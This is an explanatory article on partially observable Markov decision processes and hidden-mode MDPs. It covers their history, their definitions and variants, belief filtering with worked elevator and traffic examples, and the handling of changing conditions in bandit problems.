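# Decision-making under hidden, changing conditions: POMDPs and hidden-mode Markov decision processes

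## Background: decisions, hidden states and changing conditions

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must repeatedly act in a world it can only partly observe. The agent may be a program, a machine controller, a firm or a person. A hidden-mode Markov decision process (HM-MDP) is the special case in which the unobserved part is a mode, a variable that determines which rules the world currently follows and that can change without notice. Control engineers and operations researchers developed the general model in the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers adopted it in the 1990s, and the hidden-mode version followed at the end of that decade.

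*An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi, Yeung and Zhang, uses elevator control to motivate the hidden-mode model. An office building has a morning rush, when most people board in the lobby and ride up, an evening rush, when they ride down, and long quiet stretches in between. An idle car should wait in the lobby during the morning rush and on a higher floor during the evening rush. But the controller can't observe the traffic pattern directly. It receives only button presses, from the floors and from inside the cars, and has to infer the pattern from those. A clock would help with the rush hours, but not with an emergency meeting in the administrative office or a tea break on the tenth floor, which are the sort of events Choi and colleagues had in mind.

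### Markov decision processes

If the traffic pattern never changes, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP with four components. The first is a set of states S. For the elevator, a state is one combination of car positions and lit buttons. The second is a set of actions A, such as sending a car up or opening its doors. The third is a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The fourth is a reward function R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate payoff and might be minus one for every person still waiting.

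"Markov" refers to the assumption that T and R depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. For example, it matters that the car is on the fifth floor and which buttons are lit, but not how the car got there.

A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each state. To compare policies, the agent needs to weigh rewards now against rewards later, and the usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ to the power t of its face value. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a bit over a third. (Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this is the same as supposing that the whole process ends with probability 1 − γ at every step.) The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of all rewards from there on, and it satisfies

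V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of being here is what the agent earns now plus the discounted average value of wherever it lands.

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value. For discounted problems with no end date, a single fixed policy is optimal from every starting state, a result that Kaelbling and colleagues credit to Ronald Howard. An agent in an MDP therefore needs no memory, because it can choose its action from the current state alone.

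### Hidden states and the belief

This no longer works when the agent can't see the state directly. A POMDP is an MDP with two additions: a set of possible observations, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after taking action a and landing in state s′. The agent receives o but never sees s′. The example in Kaelbling and colleagues is a robot in an office building whose wheels slip and whose sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction. If the robot chose its action from the latest observation alone, it would do the same thing at every spot that looks the same, which fails when one such spot is next to the goal and another is at the wrong end of the corridor. Choosing actions partly at random helps a little, because it keeps the robot from circling forever. To do well, the robot has to remember what it has done and seen.

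An agent that remembers its full history must store one more action and one more observation at every step. It can instead keep a belief, which is its probability distribution over what it cannot see, given everything it has seen and done.

The same work gives a small example. Four cells lie in a row, and the third is the goal, which the agent recognizes when it stands there. The other three look identical. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and an agent that hits a wall stays put. At first the agent gives each non-goal cell a probability of one third. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10 for the first cell, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, these probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although the two observations were identical,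 the agent can now infer that it is probably in the fourth cell and should turn around.

Once the agent has computed its belief correctly, further detail about past actions or observations would not improve its estimate of the current state or raise its expected reward. The belief is therefore a sufficient statistic for the history. This makes a POMDP equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the best action depends on the history only through the belief. These results require a correct model. If the transition or observation probabilities are wrong, the agent can still compute a belief, but it may not be sufficient.

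The tiger problem, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, shows why an agent needs to track the probability of each state, not just its best guess. An agent stands before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward gives 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. Listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. With no information, opening a door has an expected reward of −45, so the agent listens. If it hears the tiger on the left, its best guess is "left", with probability 0.85, but opening the right-hand door still has an expected reward of −6.5. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, its best guess is unchanged, but the probability rises to 0.97 and the expected reward of opening the right-hand door rises to about +6.7. The optimal policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more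 times on one side than on the other. If its hearing is only 65% accurate, it should wait for a lead of five.

The elevator problem has the same structure. Its full state combines the visible state of the cars and buttons with the hidden traffic mode. A single call from the lobby is almost no evidence about the mode, but eight lobby calls out of the last ten are decent evidence for the morning rush, and the controller can start sending idle cars down.

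A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities, which an observer follows only through noisy signals. The observer's only task is to estimate which state the chain is in or has been in. Bowyer (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, describes a POMDP as a hidden Markov model with control added. For example, an economist who tries to tell from monthly figures whether a recession has begun is using a hidden Markov model. A central bank faces a POMDP because it must also set interest rates, which affect the economy.

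### Bandits and regret

A bandit is a decision problem with hidden quantities in which actions earn rewards but do not affect later states. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces several levers, or arms, with unknown payout rates, and pulls one at a time. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, counts bandits among the POMDPs. The payout rates are the hidden state, and each payout is an observation. Each pull gives information only about the arm pulled, so learning about the others means giving up some pulls of the arm that looks best so far.

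Researchers usually score bandit players by regret, the reward lost relative to a stated benchmark. If the best arm pays 1 on 60% of pulls, a gambler who knew this would earn 60 on average over 100 pulls, and a learner who earns 52 on average has a regret of 8.

Regret is measured against a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark matters particularly when the payout rates can change. One benchmark is a player who always knows the current mode. Another is a player who knows the true model, meaning what the modes are and how often they switch, but has to infer the current mode. Even perfect inference has some regret against the player who knows the mode, because it takes a few observations to notice a switch.

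### Noise, fixed unknowns and changing rules

An elevator controller can be unsure for quite different reasons, and they call for different responses.

Some of the controller's uncertainty comes from randomness under fixed rules, which it cannot reduce by learning more. Even if it knew exactly how many people per minute arrive on each floor, it could not know where the next one will press a button. The MDP's transition probabilities already include this randomness, and a good policy takes it into account.

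Some hidden facts are fixed, such as how many people work on the seventh floor, or where the tiger is while both doors stay shut. An observation from last month is then as informative as one from today, so evidence accumulates and the belief normally converges on the truth. Monahan distinguished the literature on problems where the decision maker does not know some fixed element, such as the transition probabilities, from POMDPs, where the decision maker knows all of those elements and lacks only the current state. The distinction is not sharp, because one can include an unknown constant in the state as a component that never changes, as in bandits with fixed payout rates.

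Hidden rules are harder to handle when they change, because old evidence becomes less reliable. Suppose there are two traffic modes, and the mode stays the same from one minute to the next with probability 0.99, called its persistence. A controller that was certain of the mode an hour ago, and has seen no calls since, should now give that mode a probability of only about 65%. Because the mode can keep changing, no amount of data lets the controller identify it permanently.

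A change is also hard to tell from noise at first. Six lobby calls in a row at eleven in the morning could be chance or the start of a rush. A controller that reacts immediately will respond to chance patterns, but waiting for strong evidence means running the wrong policy for the first part of every rush. The right compromise depends on how often modes switch and how different they are. This is one reason to model the switching explicitly instead of choosing a reaction speed by intuition.

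Choi and colleagues state that learning is impossible if there is no regularity in how the environment changes. They give no proof, but a simple example shows why. Suppose there are two buttons, one worth 1 point and the other 0, and a new toss of a fair coin before every round decides which is which. Past rounds then give no information about the next one, so every strategy scores half a point per round on average. A player who could see the coin would score a full point each round. After a thousand rounds, every learner therefore has an expected regret of 500 against that player, and the regret keeps growing at the same rate.

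Every method for changing conditions therefore has to assume some regularity, and methods differ mostly in which regularity they assume. A common assumption is that conditions change slowly enough for a learner to track them by continually updating. Choi and colleagues object that such a learner doesn't remember old conditions, so it has to relearn the morning rush each time it returns. They instead assume that the world moves among a small number of modes and returns to them, so what the agent learned about a mode still applies when that mode recurs. This helps when conditions do recur, but is less useful when a new tenant creates a traffic pattern the building has never had.

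### Early history

Monahan traces one strand of work on the practical problem, which predates the POMDP model, to quality control, where Girshick and Rubin asked in 1952 when to repair a machine whose condition nobody can see directly. He credits Drake's 1962 MIT thesis with the first explicit POMDP. Several people then developed the general theory at nearly the same time, including Dynkin, Aoki and Striebel, all in 1965.

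The usual reference from that year is Åström (1965), *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Karl Johan Åström was a Swedish control engineer who, as he recalls in *Early Control Development in Sweden* (2007), had joined IBM's Nordic Laboratory in Stockholm in 1961, when the company hoped to sell computers for running industrial plants. In Bowyer's account, he set out to find a control rule that minimizes the expected total cost using only the measurements made so far. He did not assume the rule's form in advance. Working backward from the last step, he showed that the measurements matter only through the state probabilities calculated from them, so the whole rule can be computed before any measurements are made. He also derived upper and lower bounds on the optimal cost, which led to a way of valuing complete or partial information relative to having none.

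Through the 1970s the subject was part of operations research, and machine maintenance was its standard example. Monahan reports an odd result that Ross found in 1971 for a machine that is either good or bad, where only an inspection reveals which. The best policy can have four zones. As the probability that the machine is bad rises, the owner should leave it alone, then inspect it, then leave it alone again, and finally replace it. Other researchers applied the same mathematics to internal audits, to teaching a student whose knowledge the teacher can only test, and to searching for a moving object. Segall's 1976 model of file storage came close to a hidden mode. The problem was to decide which of two computers should store a shared file when demand at one of them follows an unobserved Markov chain.

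The difficulty of computing solutions held the field back. Monahan credits Sondik's 1971 Stanford thesis with the first workable algorithms. Smallwood and Sondik published the method for problems with a fixed number of steps in 1973, in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. In 1978, Sondik covered discounted problems with no end point in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*. The abstract of *A survey of algorithmic methods for partially observed Markov decision processes* (1991) still describes the applied potential as "largely unrealized" because tractable methods were lacking.

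AI researchers came to POMDPs from planning. Classical planners assumed that the starting state was known and the effects of actions were certain, which suits a puzzle better than a robot whose wheels can slip. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) brought the operations research work on POMDPs to AI researchers, and a fuller 1998 treatment by Kaelbling and colleagues became the standard introduction. POMDPs appealed to these researchers partly because they need no separate category for actions that gather information. Reading a sign and walking down a corridor are both treated as actions, each with some effect on the world and on the agent's belief about it.

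The 1998 work reported that its new exact algorithm, though faster in practice than earlier ones, became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Approximate methods had produced a very good solution for a hallway with 89 states. An elevator bank has vastly more states but may have only three traffic modes, and Choi and colleagues argued that treating such a problem as a general POMDP makes it needlessly complex.

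## The hidden-mode model and its variants

A general POMDP lets the hidden part of the world depend on everything else, including what the agent does. The elevator problem is simpler because the traffic mode changes regardless of what the cars do, and it is the only thing the controller can't see. Choi and colleagues built both restrictions into the definition of the HM-MDP.

### Definition

An HM-MDP is a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions, plus a Markov chain that determines which MDP is in force. It has eight components. Q, S and A are the sets of modes, states and actions. The mode-transition function X gives the fixed probability X(m, n) that mode n follows mode m. The state-transition function Y gives the probability Y_m(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to s′ under action a while mode m is in force. The reward function R gives the average reward r_m(s, a) for taking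 action a in state s in that mode. Π and Ψ give the initial probabilities of each mode and each state.

At every step the agent sees the state but not the mode, and takes an action. The next state comes from the current mode's table in Y, and the next mode comes from the current mode's row of X.

Choi and colleagues tested the model on a road with one side blocked. Cars from the left and right share the remaining lane, and a controller decides at each step which side may go. Each of the eight states specifies whether cars are waiting on the left, whether cars are waiting on the right, and which side had the stop signal one step earlier. In one of the three modes, cars are waiting on the left with probability 0.3 and on the right with probability 0.1. Another mode reverses these probabilities, and in the third both are 0.3. The mode changes with probability 0.1 per step, and a waiting car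 incurs a penalty of 1 point.

The mode transition function X can also describe which changes are likely. In the sailing problem in *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Hadoux, Beynier and Weng, 2014), the mode is the wind direction. The wind stays the same with probability 0.5, turns to each of the two neighboring directions with probability 0.2, and reverses with probability 0.1.

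If every mode always transitions to itself, the mode is unknown but fixed, like the tiger's location. If all rows of X are identical, the mode is drawn independently at every step, as in the example with a coin toss before every round. HM-MDPs are most useful between these extremes, where a mode usually persists for a while.

### The five properties behind the model

Choi and colleagues based three of the model's assumptions on properties they saw in real control problems, out of five they listed. First, the environment is always in exactly one of a small number of modes, each with fixed rules. Second, the agent can't observe the mode and has to estimate it from state transitions. Third, mode changes are random events that the agent's actions don't influence. For example, an elevator's movements don't cause an emergency meeting.

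The model doesn't require the remaining two properties, but they make it easier to learn from data. One is that modes change infrequently. After an emergency meeting begins, people from different floors keep arriving for some time, so the controller gets a run of observations from the same mode. When Choi and colleagues tried problems with frequent changes, their learning method still did better than one for general POMDPs, though both typically needed more data.

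The other helpful property is that states far outnumber modes. Hadoux and colleagues give a formula for the number of states in the elevator problem. A building with seven floors and one car has seven call buttons on the floors and seven inside the car. Each button is on or off and the car can be at any floor, so there are 2¹⁴ × 7 = 114,688 states, but only three traffic modes. Choi and colleagues assume the number of modes is known in advance. They report that a few modes are enough to improve performance in practice and that adding more may help only a little.

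### Conversion to a POMDP

Every HM-MDP is also a POMDP. To convert it, treat each pair (mode, state) as one hidden state and let the visible part serve as the observation. The probability of moving from (m, s) to (n, s′) under action a is then

X(m, n) × Y_m(s, a, s′)

and an agent in (m, s) observes s with certainty.

In the road problem, suppose the mode with more traffic on the left is active, and cars arrive on the two sides independently. The probability that cars are waiting on both sides at the next step is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The probability that this happens and the mode stays the same is 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027. If the 0.1 chance of a mode change is split evenly between the other two modes, the probability that cars are waiting on both sides and the mode changes to a particular one of those two is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015.

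The converted problem has 3 × 8 = 24 hidden states. A general POMDP has a separate transition probability for every pair of hidden states under each action, which makes 24 × 24 × 2 = 1,152 numbers. The HM-MDP needs 8 × 8 × 2 numbers for each of the three modes, or 384, plus nine for X, for a total of 393. With M modes, N states and K actions, the counts are M²N²K for the POMDP and N²MK + M² for the HM-MDP. When there are many states, the POMDP needs about M times as many numbers as the HM-MDP. The sailing problem on a grid of 49 squares, with four wind directions and two sail positions, needs 76,832 numbers as a POMDP and 19,224 as an HM-MDP.

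A factor of three or four matters little for computer memory but more for learning, because each of these numbers must be estimated from data. A learner using the general form has to discover separately, for every state and action, that the traffic mode changes at the same rate. Choi, Zhang and Yeung (2001), in *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, call this approach less efficient than learning the HM-MDP directly.

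Large state spaces remain a problem despite the factorization. The seven-floor elevator has 114,688 states, three modes and three actions, so even as an HM-MDP it needs about 118 billion transition probabilities. Hadoux and colleagues therefore described its transitions with rules instead of a table.

### How long a mode lasts

A Markov chain over modes also fixes the distribution of how long each mode lasts. If a mode has persistence p, the probability that it lasts exactly d steps is

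p^(d − 1) × (1 − p)

because it has to survive d − 1 chances to change and then change. This is the geometric distribution, and its mean is 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, as in the road problem, a mode lasts 10 steps on average. But the likeliest duration is a single step, with probability 0.1, and every longer duration is less likely than the one before it. About half of all stays end within seven steps, while 12% go on for more than 20.

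The geometric distribution is also memoryless, so the expected remaining time is still 10 steps however long the mode has already lasted. This is reasonable if the mode ends because of an unrelated event that could come at any moment, but not for a morning rush, which is nearly over after an hour because most people have arrived. An HM-MDP with one rush-hour mode cannot represent this.

Hadoux and colleagues object to the assumption that mode durations are geometric. An elevator controller may make a decision every second, while a traffic mode can last for hours. Modelers usually handle this by making mode changes very unlikely at each step. For a rush hour that lasts two hours on average, the probability of staying in the mode at each step would be about 0.99986. This gives the right average, but the durations vary too much, with nearly 10% of rush hours ending within 12 minutes and more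 than 13% lasting over four hours. Chiappa (2018), in *Unified Treatment of Hidden Markov Switching Models*, makes the same criticism of hidden Markov models in general, calling the geometric distribution "often inappropriate" and noting that it encourages too much switching.

### Modes with explicit durations

Hadoux and colleagues replaced the Markov chain with a semi-Markov chain, which draws a duration each time it enters a mode. The resulting model is a hidden-semi-Markov-mode MDP, or HS3MDP. It has a set of MDPs, a mode-transition function C(m, m′), and a duration function H(m, m′, h), which gives the probability of staying h steps in mode m′ after arriving from mode m.

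A hidden countdown determines when the mode changes. While the countdown is above zero, the mode stays the same and the countdown drops by one per step. At zero, the process draws a new mode from C and a duration k from H, and the countdown restarts at k − 1. In POMDP form, the state is a triple of mode, visible state and remaining steps.

With this model, a designer can specify that a morning rush lasts between 50 and 70 minutes. Since H depends on the previous mode as well as the new one, the model can also represent a quiet stretch that ends in the late afternoon when it follows the morning rush but lasts all night when it follows the evening rush. Explicit durations predate this model. Chiappa traces them to Ferguson's 1980 work, which researchers in speech recognition and statistics then followed, and describes a variant that counts up from the start of a mode instead of down to its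 end.

Hadoux and colleagues prove that an HS3MDP can represent exactly the same problems as an HM-MDP. An HM-MDP is an HS3MDP in which every duration is one step, so the process draws a mode from C at every step, as a Markov chain does.

The conversion in the opposite direction replaces each mode with a series of copies, one for each possible number of remaining steps. Every copy of the morning rush has the same transitions and rewards as the original mode. With probability C(m, m′) × H(m, m′, h), a rush of h steps begins and the process jumps to copy h − 1. It then moves down one copy per step, with certainty, until it reaches copy 0 and a new mode begins. Each step depends only on the current copy, so the copies form an ordinary Markov chain.

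The HM-MDP version is much bigger, though. Suppose the road problem runs in one-minute steps and each mode can last up to 90 minutes. The HS3MDP needs 384 numbers for the state transitions, 9 for C and 810 for H, or 1,203 in total. The equivalent HM-MDP has 270 modes and needs 107,460 numbers, nearly all of them zeros or duplicates. If durations have no upper limit, the HM-MDP needs infinitely many modes.

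This saving applies to the description of the problem, but an agent that tracks an HS3MDP exactly still needs a belief with a probability for each of the 270 combinations of mode and remaining time.

### Actions that affect the mode

The assumption that actions don't affect the mode is harmless for elevators but not for every application. Hadoux and colleagues mention the stock market, where a large purchase can influence the market. Choi and colleagues suggest letting an MDP govern the modes in such cases, so that the chance of a mode change depends on the agent's action. In the road problem, if mode changes depended on both the state and the action, the mode table would grow from 9 numbers to 144, bringing the total to 528, still less than half of what the general POMDP needs.

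Dropping the assumption that the agent sees the state has a larger effect. Choi and colleagues point out that an HM-MDP with partly observable states can represent anything a POMDP can. Modes then no longer limit which problems the model can represent, though they may still be a convenient way to describe one.

### Modes that look the same

The definition allows modes that behave identically, and an agent can't tell such modes apart. Amiri and Magnússon (2025) prove a version of this in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*. Their "switching non-stationary MDP" is essentially an HM-MDP. For any method of guessing the mode from past states and actions, they construct a problem with m modes in which the guess is right with probability only 1/m. All modes in this problem have the same state transitions, and the mode is drawn independently at random at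 each step.

Amiri and Magnússon conclude that belief-based methods don't apply when the agent doesn't know the model, and study agents that choose actions based only on the visible state. They show that, for these agents, standard learning methods converge to the best policy for an average of the modes, weighted by how often each occurs.

The proof covers a worst case, however, and doesn't show that inference fails when modes differ and persist. Suppose that in the earlier example, with one button worth 1 point and the other 0, the 1-point button stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.9. Each button is worth half a point on average, so an agent that plans for the average environment earns 0.5 per round. An agent that stays with a button after a win and switches after a loss earns 0.9 per round, without needing to know the probability of persistence.

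The agent in this example infers the mode from rewards. Amiri and Magnússon's theorem doesn't include rewards in the evidence, and neither do Choi and colleagues, who estimate the mode from state transitions only. When modes differ mainly in their rewards, the modeler has to include the latest reward in what the agent observes, or the agent will ignore its best evidence.

### Related models

Several research groups have defined models in which a hidden variable selects the rules, and the models' names are easy to confuse. The table compares the models by whether the hidden variable changes, whether actions can affect it, and whether it is discrete.

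| Model | Example of the hidden variable | Does it change? | Can actions affect it? | Is it discrete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-mode MDP | Traffic pattern in a building | Yes, possibly at any step | No | Yes |
| Hidden-semi-Markov-mode MDP | Traffic pattern and its remaining time | Yes, when its duration runs out | No | Yes |
| Hidden-model MDP | Which expert's model of a bird population is right | No | No | Yes |
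| Latent MDP | What type of user the agent is serving | Only between episodes | No | Yes |
| Hidden-parameter MDP | Weight and length of a bat | Only between tasks, and the agent knows when | No | No |
| Mixed-observability MDP | Position of an underwater vehicle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dynamic contextual MDP | Whether a user will answer a question | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the agent sees past values |

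A hidden-model MDP is an HM-MDP whose mode never changes. In *MOMDPs*, Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) use one to plan the conservation of the Gouldian finch, a northern Australian bird threatened by grazing, feral cats and badly timed fires. Four experts each supplied a model of how the population would respond to four possible actions. The managers can observe the state of the population, so only the correct model is hidden. Each response they observe shifts their belief toward the models that predicted it.

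In a latent MDP, each episode runs on one of M MDPs, which is drawn at the start and kept until the episode ends. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, list "hidden-model MDP", "contextual MDP", "multi-modal Markov decision process" and "concurrent MDP" among the earlier names for the same framework. They study an agent that does not know the M MDPs at first and has to learn them over many episodes.

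In the worst case, planning with a fixed hidden variable is about as hard as planning with a changing one. Chadès and colleagues prove that planning a fixed number of steps ahead in a hidden-model MDP is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. General POMDPs are in the same class. The proof uses a problem similar to twenty questions, in which a player has to identify an unknown object with a limited number of questions. Each question can have several valid answers, and the player gets one of them at random. In the proof, each possible object becomes a hidden model, each question becomes an action and each answer becomes a visible state. The best sequence of questions is hard to work out even though the questions don't change the object. Planning in an HM-MDP is at least as hard, because its modes can be permanent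 and it can therefore contain the same game.

Learning is also hard in the worst case. Kwon and colleagues show that finding even a nearly optimal policy for a latent MDP with M modes can take a number of episodes that grows as the number of state-action pairs to the power M. With 8 states and 2 actions, each additional mode multiplies this bound by 16. They also show that the number of episodes becomes manageable if the modes differ enough.

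A finite list of modes is awkward when the hidden quantity varies smoothly. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) gives the example of an agent that swings bats of different weights and lengths. A few real-valued parameters determine the dynamics, so experience with several bats helps with a new one of intermediate length. The parameters stay fixed during a task, and the agent knows when it has picked up a new bat, so it doesn't have to detect when they change.

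Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested this on a pole balanced on a moving cart. They trained the model on data from seven settings of the pole's mass and length, then gave it 50 data points from each of 25 settings. Its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.00026, compared with 0.0084 for a model that used only the 50 new points. But a model that pooled all the data, as if every pole were the same, did almost as well, with an error of 0.00027. Identifying the particular pole mainly helped to predict changes in velocity.

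Mixed-observability MDPs are a broader class that includes HM-MDPs, HS3MDPs and hidden-model MDPs. In *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, Ong, Png and colleagues split the state into a part x that the agent sees and a part y that it doesn't. The hidden part may change, and the change may depend on the action and on x. Their example is an underwater vehicle that knows its depth and orientation but not its horizontal position. With 100 positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations, an ordinary POMDP belief has 12,500 entries. Because the vehicle knows its depth and orientation, it needs a belief over only the 100 positions.

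The same saving applies to HM-MDPs, where the belief covers only the modes, and it is largest when there are few modes and many states. Chadès and colleagues measured it on two versions of the finch problem. With 81 visible states and two candidate models, an exact POMDP method took 704 seconds to plan four steps ahead, while a version that exploits the visible part of the state took 0.59 seconds. With two visible states and four candidate models, planning five steps ahead took 349 and 107 seconds, respectively.

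In a dynamic contextual MDP, the mode, called the context, can depend on the whole history of states, actions and earlier modes, whereas an HM-MDP assumes that the mode changes by itself. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, had recommendation systems in mind, where a user's willingness to respond depends on everything the system has shown so far. In their example, the mode is whether the user answers the system's latest question. The system observes this right after asking, so it knows the past modes but not how the history influences the next one. If the next mode depended only on the most recent state, action and mode, the agent could add the last mode to the state and get an ordinary MDP. This doesn't work in an HM-MDP, because the mode never becomes visible.

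More recent models mix these features. In *DynaMITE-RL* (2024), the mode is constant within a session and changes between sessions according to a Markov rule, but the agent can't see when one session ends and the next begins. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) starts from a hidden-parameter model and lets the parameters change while a robot is driving, for example when it moves from firm ground onto ice. The robot detects change points from its own motion and matches its current dynamics to a library of situations it has met before, so the model again resembles one with a discrete set of modes.

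Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, combine a fixed hidden model with partly hidden states and assign no prior probabilities to the candidate models. Their method finds the candidate on which the current policy does worst, adjusts the policy to do better there, and repeats. It handled sets of more than 100,000 candidates. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same definition and worst-case objective. The worst-case objective suits a designer who can list the possible models but can't say how likely each one is. However, a single far-fetched candidate can determine the whole policy.

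## Inferring the current mode

An agent that knows the modes of an HM-MDP and how they switch can compute its exact belief about the current mode using a filter, a rule that updates the belief after every step. Estimating the modes from data is harder and builds on the same rule.

### The filter

Let b(m) be the probability that the agent gives to mode m before a transition. The agent takes action a in state s and sees the next state s′. The filter first multiplies each b(m) by Y_m(s, a, s′), the probability that mode m gave to this transition. It then moves probability between modes according to X, since the mode may have just changed, and divides by the total so that the new belief sums to one. For each mode n,

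b′(n) = (1/K) Σ X(m, n) Y_m(s, a, s′) b(m)

where the sum runs over all modes m. The total K is also the probability that the agent's old belief gave to the transition it then saw.

With three modes, an update takes about a dozen multiplications, however many states there are. The same recursion works outside control problems. Chiappa derives it for time series in which each observation depends on earlier ones. The computation per step grows as the square of the number of modes.

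In an HS3MDP, where the belief covers both the mode n and the remaining steps h, the update that Hadoux and colleagues give is

b′(n, h) = (1/K) [Y_n(s, a, s′) b(n, h + 1) + Σ C(m, n) H(m, n, h + 1) Y_m(s, a, s′) b(m, 0)]

The first term covers the case where mode n was already in force and its countdown drops by one. The sum covers the case where some mode m has ended and n begins. Hadoux and colleagues store all these probabilities exactly because the usual approximation, a particle filter, tracks only a random sample of guesses, and in large problems it can be left with no plausible ones.

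Tracking how long a mode has lasted changes how the agent interprets evidence. Suppose a morning rush always lasts between 50 and 70 minutes, and the agent is sure that one began ten minutes ago. Two quiet minutes then leave its belief unchanged, because the rush can't be over. At minute 55, the same two quiet minutes are decent evidence that the rush has ended. A filter that assumes a fixed probability of the mode persisting would respond identically both times.

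### A worked example

Suppose that an event, such as a call from the lobby, occurs at each step with probability 0.8 in mode A and 0.2 in mode B, and that each mode persists to the next step with probability 0.9. During a long run of events, the agent's belief in A before each observation settles at 0.872. If a step then passes without an event, the evidence lowers this belief to about 0.63, and the chance of a switch lowers it further, to 0.603. After a second step without an event, and again allowing for a switch, the belief is 0.320.

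The table shows the same calculation for modes that last longer.

| Persistence | After a long run of events | After 1 non-event | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.872 | 0.603 | 0.320 | 0.184 |
| 0.99 | 0.987 | 0.940 | 0.790 | 0.486 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.974 | 0.904 |

If the mode could never change, each event would multiply the odds on A by four without limit. After 20 events the odds would be about a trillion to one, and it would take 20 non-events to bring them back to even. The possibility of a switch prevents this buildup. With a persistence of 0.9, the belief in A before an observation cannot exceed 0.9, however long the run of events. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) describes this leveling off as saturation.

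Researchers who study human judgment often write the two-mode filter in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds on one mode. If the log-odds are L after one observation and the mode switches with probability H, then before the next observation they are

L + log[(1 − H)/H + e^(−L)] − log[(1 − H)/H + e^L]

and the next observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* fits this formula to people who predict which of two sources will produce the next tone. Their fitted H shows how often they think the source switches, which need not be how often it does.

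### False alarms and delay

Suppose the agent changes its policy once its belief in mode A falls below one half. With a persistence of 0.9, this takes two non-events in a row. Any two given steps in mode A are both non-events 4% of the time, so the agent will sometimes change its policy when the mode hasn't changed. With a persistence of 0.99, it takes three non-events in a row. Any three given steps in mode A are all non-events only 0.8% of the time, but the agent will also react later to a real switch. Reducing both false alarms and delays requires better evidence.

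*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* measured this trade-off in people, who had to report the current direction of moving dots that could reverse without warning. When the motion was hard to see, median accuracy within 300 milliseconds of a reversal was only 7% if reversals were rare and 40% if they were frequent. With more time after the reversal, accuracy rose to 84% and 70%, respectively. An ideal filter would have reached about 35% with rare reversals and 45% with frequent ones just after a reversal, so people held on to the old direction for too long, especially when they expected few reversals. The trade-off was much weaker when the motion was easy to see.

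### Letting old data fade

An agent that has no list of modes can give less weight to old data. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyzes two ways to do this. A discounted average weights a reward from k steps ago by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1 and is separate from the discount on future rewards. A sliding window averages only the rewards from the last τ steps.

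In the example with modes A and B, a window of ten steps estimates the event rate with a standard error of about 0.13. After a switch from A to B, the estimate moves halfway to the new rate in five steps. A window of 100 steps lowers the standard error to 0.04, but the estimate then takes 50 steps to move halfway.

The best window therefore depends on how often conditions change. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) reports that regret bounds have been proven for a discount of 1 − √(N/T)/4 or a window of 2√(T ln T / N), where N is the number of changes in T steps. For ten changes in 10,000 steps, the discount is 0.992 and the window is about 190 steps. Both settings require the designer to know N in advance, which is rarely realistic.

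Even a well-chosen window has a drawback. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) studies how old observations slow a bandit player down. In one example, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until a change point and 1 afterward. If the player tried the second arm 30 times before the change, its average for that arm stays below 0.5 until it has tried the arm 30 more times. A player that mostly pulls the arm with the best average will take a very long time to make those 30 tries.

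A window limits this inertia, but Mendelson and Tadmor prove that no window length makes the standard sliding-window method close to optimal, even with at most one change point. A short window repeatedly discards the evidence about which of two similar arms is better, and a long one retains too much stale data. In the worst case, the method's regret over T steps grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), while other methods achieve roughly T^(1/2). With a hundred times as many steps, regret grows by a factor of about 22 at the first rate and 10 at the second. This result is compatible with the good guarantees that Garivier and Moulines proved, because those hold the difference between arms fixed, while Mendelson and Tadmor choose the hardest difference for each window.

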